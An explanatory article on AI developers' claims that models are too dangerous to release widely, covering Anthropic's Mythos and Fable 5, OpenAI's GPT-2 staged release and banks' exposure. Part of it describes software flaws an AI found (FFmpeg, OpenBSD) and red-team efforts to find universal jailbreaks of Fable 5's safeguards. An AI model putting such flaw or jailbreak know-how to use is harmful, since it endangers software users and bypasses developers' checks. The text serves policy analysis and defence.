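# Claims that an AI model is too dangerous to release widely, and how banks, regulators and the public respond

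## What it means to call a model too dangerous to release

AI developers sometimes announce a new model while declining to release it widely because of the harm it could do. The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic described its language model Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said the model could outdo almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. That same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury to discuss the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

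The phrase "too dangerous to release" is mostly other people's wording, not Anthropic's. Davies, in *Why Anthropic's new Mythos AI model has Washington and Wall Street worked up*, attributed it to the company, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, described the decision to restrict access to Mythos in nearly the same terms. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. The phrase sounds like a fact about the model, whereas Anthropic described a choice about who may use it and gave a reason. A more exact term is "restricted-release claim", meaning a developer's statement that a model is too capable or risky to offer to everyone, together with a limit on who may use it.

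### Capability, lead, harm and remedy

A restricted-release claim has four parts, and people who argue about one often have different parts in mind.

- Capability: the model can do what the developer describes.
- Lead: others cannot do it yet.
- Harm: wide access would do serious damage.
- Remedy: restricting access reduces that damage.

Anthropic's announcement contains all four. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, predicted that similar skills would soon spread to other developers, warned that the consequences could be severe, and presented early access for defenders as the answer.

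An invented case shows that some parts of the claim that a model is too dangerous to release can be true while others are false. A company reports that its new model can open the electronic locks on hotel doors, and testers confirm it. The capability is real, but the company has no lead if two models already on sale can open the same locks. If no other model can, wide access might still do little harm, provided the lock-makers can send a fix to every door overnight. If they cannot, and thieves with the model would empty thousands of rooms, restricting access may still not prevent the thefts. The company could give the model only to the three largest lock-makers, but if most of the weak locks came from a firm that went bankrupt years ago, nobody would be left to repair them.

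Each part of the claim also needs its own kind of evidence. A laboratory test can settle whether a model has a skill, but showing that it leads its rivals requires running them on the same tasks. The harm depends on the state of the world's software and on what criminals do. Judging whether restricting release helped requires estimating what would have happened over the same months if the model had been on open sale. A government tester who confirms the capability has therefore not confirmed the lead, the harm or the value of the restriction.

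### Forms of restriction

Developers can restrict access to a model to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale. Five forms of restriction matter most for models that a developer calls dangerous.

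The loosest arrangement is public release with safeguards, in which anyone may use the model but filters stop or divert some requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. When separate AI systems called classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, for instance, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

A somewhat tighter approach limits access to verified users, who apply and prove who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a request for working attack code against a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. The version for verified defenders writes the code but will not aim it at a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI opened to a smaller group under stronger checks,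 will do both. OpenAI trained this last version mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

Under partner access, the developer chooses who can use the model. Mythos Preview went to roughly fifty organisations for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's wider release to users who pass verification. A developer can use several forms of access at once. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5 to the public, and both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

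In a staged release, the developer publishes the model in steps over time, by size or by group of users, and watches for misuse between steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The first step can be narrower than a partner programme, and Solaiman places staged release next to fully closed. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for such a sequence for advanced security work with a later model, first with a small group of testers and then with a wider set of defenders.

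Under the tightest restrictions, only the developer's own staff use the model. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, before any partner had it. Internal use also carries risks, and before allowing it, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

Most of these forms depend on the model staying on computers that the developer controls. A user sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, but never gets a copy of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to a researcher named Shevlane, who called it structured access. The developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access, sometimes quickly. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and disabled two models for every customer to comply, according to its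 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later restored access.

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that training produces, gives up control over how people use it. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot delete the copies, see what people do with them, or stop users from removing the safeguards through further training. Publishing weights in stages lets the developer delay later stages, but not recall weights that are already out.

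### Flaws, patches and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, describes one in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each patch of the picture. The highest value a table entry can hold is 65,535, which the programmers used to mean "no owner yet". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice is numbered 65,535. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which gets that number. The program then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice, writes data where it should not, and crashes. The flaw had survived 16 years of human review and automated testing.

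An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Some vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be one of them. A developer who reports thousands of vulnerabilities has therefore not necessarily found thousands of ways to break in.

A patch is a correction to software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Researchers who study real attacks use the term differently. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses it for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public. A flaw remains dangerous after a patch appears because many users install the patch late. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the patch also helps attackers find the flaw, since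 they can compare the old code with the new. Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE, an entry in the public international list of software vulnerabilities that gives a date, the software's maker and usually the finder's name. It also gets a severity score of up to 10, and specialists call a score of 9 or higher critical. Mosk noted that CVE counts include only the flaws people have found, checked and decided to publish, and that the number still in the software is unknown.

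Two kinds of test come up often. In a capture-the-flag test, a model must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. One of AISI's ranges takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and has no active defenders.

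### Why one skill serves both sides

Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Its skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

After a vulnerability is discovered, an attacker has to build an exploit and use it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this difference as a mathematical game with three players, the AI developer, a defender and an attacker. In each round, a working exploit does damage *d*(1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage if nobody has the patch and *c* is the share of users who have installed it. That share is zero until the patch ships and then grows by a fixed amount each round.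 If a tenth of users install the patch per round, an attacker still does 70% of the full damage three rounds after it ships.

In this game, giving the better model to both sides does not help the defender and can hurt, because the attacker's path is still shorter. Withholding it from both changes nothing. The defender gains a useful lead only by getting early access alone. That is the theoretical case for the remedy, and it depends heavily on the attacker staying a generation behind while the defenders work. If a comparable model is on sale elsewhere, the lead disappears whatever the developer does.

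Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in the longer term. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued that cheaper tools can favour attackers even when both sides adopt them equally fast, because a defender must protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more eventually, and cited the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledged that attackers might gain in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

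### Why banks are exposed

Bloomberg noted that none of the examples Anthropic published in April involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Banks still had reason to pay attention, because they use the kinds of software in which Anthropic said it had found flaws.

Aldasoro and colleagues described banks' long chains of in-house, commercial and open-source code, some of it in legacy systems, and their heavy reliance on outside suppliers. Old systems are awkward to patch because a bank can hardly take its account records offline to test a fix. A flaw in a shared supplier's product can expose many banks at once. Sharing suppliers also weakens the incentive to look for flaws, because a bank that finds one in a common product pays for the search while every other customer benefits.

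An attack on one bank can also harm banks the intruder never entered, because a bank that cannot send payments leaves others short of money they were counting on that day. Banks depend on confidence more than most businesses do, because they lend out money that depositors may withdraw at any time. Customers who cannot see their balances for a day may move their savings even if nobody has stolen anything. A supervisor can therefore have good reason to act on a developer's warning even if they think it is probably exaggerated.

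### Three readings and what each predicts

People have read the Mythos announcement as a response to real capability, as marketing, and as both. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that the capability was real. He wrote that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 out of general caution, whereas selling Mythos openly would give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software. Others see the warning itself as advertising, and the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, collected reports that small, cheap models had found some of the same flaws. The AI critic Gary Marcus took a middle position in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He credited Anthropic with restraint, but also passed on a friend's remark that outsiders cannot tell justified alarm from advertising.

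The readings do lead to different expectations.

| Reading | Outside tests | Rivals' models | Developer's later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real capability | A clear jump over earlier models, on tasks the developer did not choose | No equal at first; rivals catch up with stronger models of their own | Keeps the limit while it costs sales; loosens it when safeguards hold up or patches are in place |
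| Marketing | Little difference from models already on sale | Existing models, even cheap ones, do the same work | Drops the limit when the publicity fades or a competitor moves, with no new safeguard to explain it |
| Both | A real jump, but smaller or narrower than advertised | Equals appear within weeks or months | Keeps real limits and also uses them to sell |

Some of these predictions are hard to check. A cheap model that recognises a flaw when given the right piece of code has not shown that it could have found that flaw in a million lines. Later conduct is also ambiguous. Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and two months later it released Fable 5 with new ones. People who believe the danger was real can see this as Anthropic meeting its condition, while people who suspect marketing can see the earlier warnings as promotion for the launch. The safeguards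 are better evidence than the release, if outsiders are allowed to attack them. The "both" reading is the hardest to check, because almost any result fits it until the person who holds it says which of the four parts are sound and which are inflated.

Conduct is most convincing when it is a costly signal, an act that is believable because someone making a false claim would lose a lot by doing it. Turning away customers seems to be one, but only if the company could have served them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has noted that costly signals can create a conflict between transparency and security, and Anthropic faced that problem in April. More than 99% of the flaws it had found had no patch yet, so it could not safely describe them, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic hashes, short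 codes computed from a document that no longer match if anyone alters it, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but other people can't judge whether the flaw is as serious as the company said until they can read the document.

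## Earlier models held back: GPT-2 and the cases that followed

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced its language model GPT-2 but held it back, as Anthropic later did with a model of its own. Hugh Zhang wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, so people can compare OpenAI's fears with what followed, and some now cite the comparison as a reason to doubt newer warnings.

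### OpenAI's announcement and the press

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), over ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports GPT-2's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from the passage before it. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2. OpenAI also reported that the model repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable.

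The company worried that people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the full weights, training code and training data.

OpenAI was confident in the model's capability but much less confident in the rest of its claim. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

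The headlines reflected little of that doubt. The next day, a blog post about The Verge's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) linked to a Guardian article headed "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". The headline attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but it doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. Still, OpenAI had sought the coverage. According to The Next Web, it had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo. The Next Web called this normal practice but thought the model was neither sexy nor scary.

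### The dispute of 2019

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, that the company was hyping its work, spreading fear and making the result harder to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He said that the work was good, that withholding it made it look even better while preventing replication, and that the company could also talk about saving the world.

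Ryan Lowe, a McGill University doctoral student who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, examined this theory at more length in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He agreed that the company had a motive, since publicity could bring a non-profit more donations, and that it had sought coverage by giving journalists access to the model. He conceded that outsiders could not rule out money and influence as the main aim, and that he believed OpenAI's stated reasons largely because he knew the people. But he also noted that OpenAI had given outsiders something to check by publishing hundreds of unselected samples and stating how many tries each showcased sample had taken. He had often seen other papers, including his own, disclose less.

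Zhang accepted that misuse was a fair concern but still wanted the model released. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about them protects no one, but that knowing about deceptive ones, such as photo editing, does offer protection. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that anyone could alter a photograph, whereas Photoshop did far less damage because everybody knew about it. Zhang expected public awareness to limit the harm from fake text too. He added that other scientists need the code to check extraordinary claims.

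Zhang also doubted GPT-2's capability and thought that no published sample was good enough for direct misuse. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, for example, the animals have a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. After publication, one of GPT-2's creators told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the real ones were much closer in quality to the selected ones, which weakened part of his argument.

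Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Someone had flooded the US communications regulator with comments against net neutrality, and people noticed because the comments followed almost the same format. GPT-2 could write thousands of short comments that all differed. Zelikman doubted that scepticism would protect people as it had with photographs, because people communicate mostly through speech and writing. The obvious defences also had drawbacks, since verifying every user would end anonymity and relying on a circle of trusted contacts would reinforce echo chambers.

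Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably put a copy online within months, and that the governments and companies with the most to gain from the tool could build their own. He still saw value in withholding it, partly because researchers and lawmakers could debate release using a fairly harmless example before a more dangerous one arrived.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) tried to estimate how much time OpenAI had gained by withholding the model. Howard had co-founded fast.ai, an AI research and teaching group, and had helped develop the methods behind such models. He estimated that training GPT-2 in a month would take 80 graphics processors, or ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. He doubled the total of roughly $50,000 to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. He thought a competent organisation would need at least a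 couple of months to copy the model.

Howard thought this breathing room was useful. Security researchers who find a flaw normally warn those affected before publishing the details, and he wanted AI developers to do the same. But $100,000 is a much smaller obstacle for a foreign government running a disinformation campaign than for the volunteers and small organisations that might expose it, so the restriction would stop more defenders than serious attackers. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

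Howard and Zelikman both expected copies within months and thought the best-funded attackers could make their own. They disagreed about whether a few months of public discussion were worth more than a few months of wider access for defenders. The argument over publicity had little bearing on that question, because a company can want attention and also be right about the risk.

### Nine months of staged release

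In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no schedule for releasing larger versions. In May it switched to staged release, as MIT Technology Review reported, and gave selected partners early access to the biggest versions. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | Share of full size | Published with it |
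|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Full weights, software for detecting GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

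The technical report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's work with four outside groups between stages of the release. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's text, and a counterterrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. A team at the University of Texas studied how to detect the model's text, and one at the University of Oregon studied bias.

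The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects a human and a model working together. When Cornell later compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale, text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. That reasoning was sensible but incomplete, because the February warning had been about deception "at scale", and a credibility score for single articles doesn't measure how cheaply somebody can produce thousands of them.

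The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower set of texts. They used white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the resulting model could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had done so.

GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. On a website with a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of those posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

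OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company found no sign that they had written code to do this or had done it. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat and that a determined group could build its own model without waiting for a release.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it that month, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI* in the AI newsletter The Batch. Howard and Zelikman had been roughly right about the timing. Other developers had already published larger models when OpenAI released the full version, so the delay was protecting very little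 by then. The company said it had kept to its stages anyway to give the field a complete test case.

### Imitators, copies and a leak

Some developers followed OpenAI's example during 2019. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, built a conversational system on GPT-2 but did not release the large version. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a system that wrote fake news articles, and withheld its larger versions while they studied how to detect its output. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it said matched the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. In August, OpenAI cited such decisions as evidence that developers could coordinate, though with difficulty.

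Clark later came to nearly the opposite view. In 2024, by then working at Anthropic, he wrote in *Import AI 375* that the slow release had probably encouraged people to build and publish rival models to prove OpenAI wrong. He suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2. One of his examples is GROVER, which OpenAI had counted as a success for restraint. Both descriptions could be true, since GROVER's makers could have built it in response to GPT-2 and then limited its release. Clark's suspicion remains a well-informed guess, because nobody can observe how many copies people would have made if OpenAI had released the model in February.

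Stability AI's staged release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 ended much faster. The company first let people use the model, which generates images from written descriptions, on computers it controlled, and it planned to publish the weights afterwards. Solaiman reported that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The leak cut short the time Stability AI had to watch for misuse before giving up control. Solaiman noted that serious research on social effects usually takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

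GPT-2's restriction failed because rivals built copies, and Stable Diffusion's failed because a file leaked. Better security would have helped only with Stable Diffusion. Larger models are harder to copy. GPT-3, OpenAI's much bigger successor to GPT-2, had no openly published equivalent for more than two years. A lead of a few months is therefore typical of a model that costs $100,000 to train, but it is little help in predicting the lead of one that costs thousands of times more.

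### Does a past false alarm discredit later warnings?

People who cite GPT-2 argue that similar warnings should be treated as hype, because OpenAI warned of harm, released the model anyway, and nothing much happened. OpenAI has since endorsed part of this argument. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributes the caution to a belief that AI would leap suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and that developers therefore had to practise for the leap on weak systems.

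Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, rejected this account. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said no part of the decision had rested on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the revised history would put the burden of proof on anyone urging caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company would stop "shipping". Brundage was defending his own work, and the staged plan dates from May rather than February. But the 2019 announcement supports him on the reason for the decision, since it discusses fake news, impersonation and spam and doesn't mention a sudden leap.

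Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the fears about GPT-2 look silly now, but that in February 2019 nobody knew what the full model would do in public. He argued that OpenAI released it gradually to find out while it could still stop. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights, it could stop only by withholding the next larger version.

Withholding a model can be sensible even if the alarm about it is false. When a feared harm does not appear, there are at least three possible explanations, and for GPT-2 each implies a different pattern of misuse. If the alarm was false, misuse should have stayed low after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. If the delay was useful, misuse should have jumped at that point, unless people had used the nine months to build defences. If the harm was real but came later by other means, the predicted abuses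 should have eventually appeared with other models.

Clark's retrospective fits the first and third explanations best. He wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was churning out low-quality writing to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He thought OpenAI's mistake was imagining an adversary as skilled as itself. Few such adversaries exist, and abuse became common only when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use.

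GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm, but the kind of harm OpenAI described did occur later. There is little sign that the delay prevented serious damage, since the main technical defence it produced was a detector that OpenAI did not trust on its own. A longer delay could not have prevented the later abuses either, because training a model like GPT-2 became much cheaper. Clark put the cost at around $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later cost at only $20.

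The evidence for these judgements is thin. Clark offered his own assessment, not a count of incidents. Fake text that succeeds goes unnoticed, and OpenAI had shown that detection was unreliable, so "no strong evidence of misuse" could mean that misuse went undetected.

Even if GPT-2 was a clear false alarm, one case should change people's minds only a little. Suppose somebody thinks a developer is equally likely to be exaggerating or merely careful. An exaggerating developer's warnings prove false nine times in ten, and a careful one's five times in ten, because a careful developer will sometimes hold back a harmless model. After one false alarm, the probability that the developer exaggerates rises from 50% to 64%. After three independent ones, it reaches 85%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record would be much stronger evidence than a single example. The restrictions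 on GROVER and AI21's model add little independent evidence, because their makers were reacting to GPT-2 and worried about the same sort of harm.

The GPT-2 case is more relevant to Anthropic than to most companies. Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both helped write the 2019 announcement. A critic can fairly say that people who misjudged the timing and severity of one danger might misjudge another. Clark made a similar point in 2024, writing that people in his position have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how bad they will be.

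He also regretted that OpenAI had not run enough experiments. It had some data on whether people believed synthetic news, for example, but none to support the warning about impersonation. So outsiders in 2019 had to judge a prediction about how strangers would behave. Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws is easier to check, because a tester can give the model a piece of software and see whether it breaks in.

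## What Anthropic and OpenAI said and did in 2026

Anthropic's claim about Mythos first reached the public by accident. The company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in an online data store that anyone could search, including a draft blog post announcing the model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described the draft on 26 March, twelve days before the launch. Anthropic blamed human error and closed the data store to the public.

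In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It warned that a wave of similar models would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to give some organisations early access to strengthen their code first. The draft therefore contained all four parts of the later claim before anyone outside the company had reacted to it, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic added the warning to exploit press attention. It is weaker evidence that the company believed the warning. Anthropic had plainly written the draft for the public, with headings and a publication date already in place, and a private memo would be stronger evidence of what it believed.

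According to the draft, the model was also expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, which are more ordinary reasons for a small launch. A spokesperson told Nolan that testing with a small group of early customers was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic could have been concerned about both running costs and misuse, but the restriction is harder to interpret because the company might have started with few customers anyway.

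### The terms of 7 April

In its announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but added that its eventual goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". This left open the general release of later models of the same strength, provided Anthropic first developed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which was less capable and so less risky.

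Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold Mythos back did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under those rules, it had concluded that catastrophic risks from the model, such as help with biological weapons, remained low. Because the decision was voluntary, outsiders had no published threshold to check it against and had to rely on Anthropic's judgement about when the safeguards were good enough.

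Six weeks later, Anthropic researchers were more specific about the danger in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one, and less about its ability to find complex flaws. Anthropic later separated its public and restricted models on much the same basis.

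The April announcement names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Three others, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, run large cloud computing services. Apple, Cisco, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also joined. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, but under their terms they could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Some had already been using it for several weeks.

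Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Mythos was therefore on sale, but only to customers Anthropic had picked. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs of the model on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. At that rate, $100 million would pay for roughly 5,000 searches of that size. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it supplied them as computing time.

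### What outsiders could check in April

Company documents are good evidence of the terms of a release, because Apple or Google could have contradicted Anthropic the same day if it had invented a partner or misstated a price. The documents are weaker evidence of what a model can do, because the company chooses which results to publish. In April, outsiders had two ways to check the results.

The first was to examine the flaws that software makers had already patched, which Carlini and colleagues described in full. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. For each new report, it checked that the end of the stretch was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could name a starting point about two billion positions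 away from the real data. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other, and at that distance the result was too big for the space that held it, so its sign flipped. The system then treated the starting point as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

Anyone with the old code can follow these steps to crash a test machine, and so confirm that the flaw was real and see how serious it was. The test doesn't show how much human help the model had. Carlini and colleagues said they had essentially asked it to find a vulnerability and then left it to work, but outsiders had no other evidence of this.

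The second way was to use the cryptographic hashes of documents describing flaws that had no patch yet. One hash covers a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' rented computers separate from one another. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, but said Mythos had found a way for one customer's machine to write into the host computer's memory and had failed to build a working exploit. When Anthropic publishes the document, a reader can run it through the public formula SHA-3 and compare the result with the hash from April. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the 135-day deadline fell on 20 August.

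Neither method could confirm the headline figure of thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic based that figure on the model's own severity ratings and a check by security contractors it had hired. The contractors reviewed 198 reports, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated the total by assuming that the remaining reports would be confirmed at the same rate, though they acknowledged that they could not be certain. But Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to the contractors first, so the 198 were not a random sample, and the remaining reports might be confirmed less often.

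The April documents were weakest as evidence that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Carlini and colleagues mostly compared Mythos with earlier Anthropic models, which shows the company's progress but reveals little about what its competitors had.

### How Anthropic widened access

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of them as suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would limit how long the restriction could help defenders.

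In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the company's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Axios noted that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months before it offered a public version.

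The two statements are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Anthropic did not build the safeguards in the week between them, since it said on 9 June that it had been improving them for months. Perhaps it had a higher standard in mind on 2 June, when it wrote that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately imprecise and sent most biology and chemistry requests, along with many harmless security questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, anyone relying on the 2 June post would have badly misjudged what the company was about to do.

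Anthropic published some evidence that the new safeguards worked. It had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch people using them, and it began recording all use of its Mythos-class models and keeping the records for 30 days.

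These results suggest that an ordinary criminal would struggle to get attack code from Fable 5 in its first weeks. They don't rule out success by a patient, well-funded group, and Anthropic expected such groups to try.

From June onwards, Anthropic paired each public Fable model with a Mythos version for vetted users.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Limits on security work |
|---|---|---|---|
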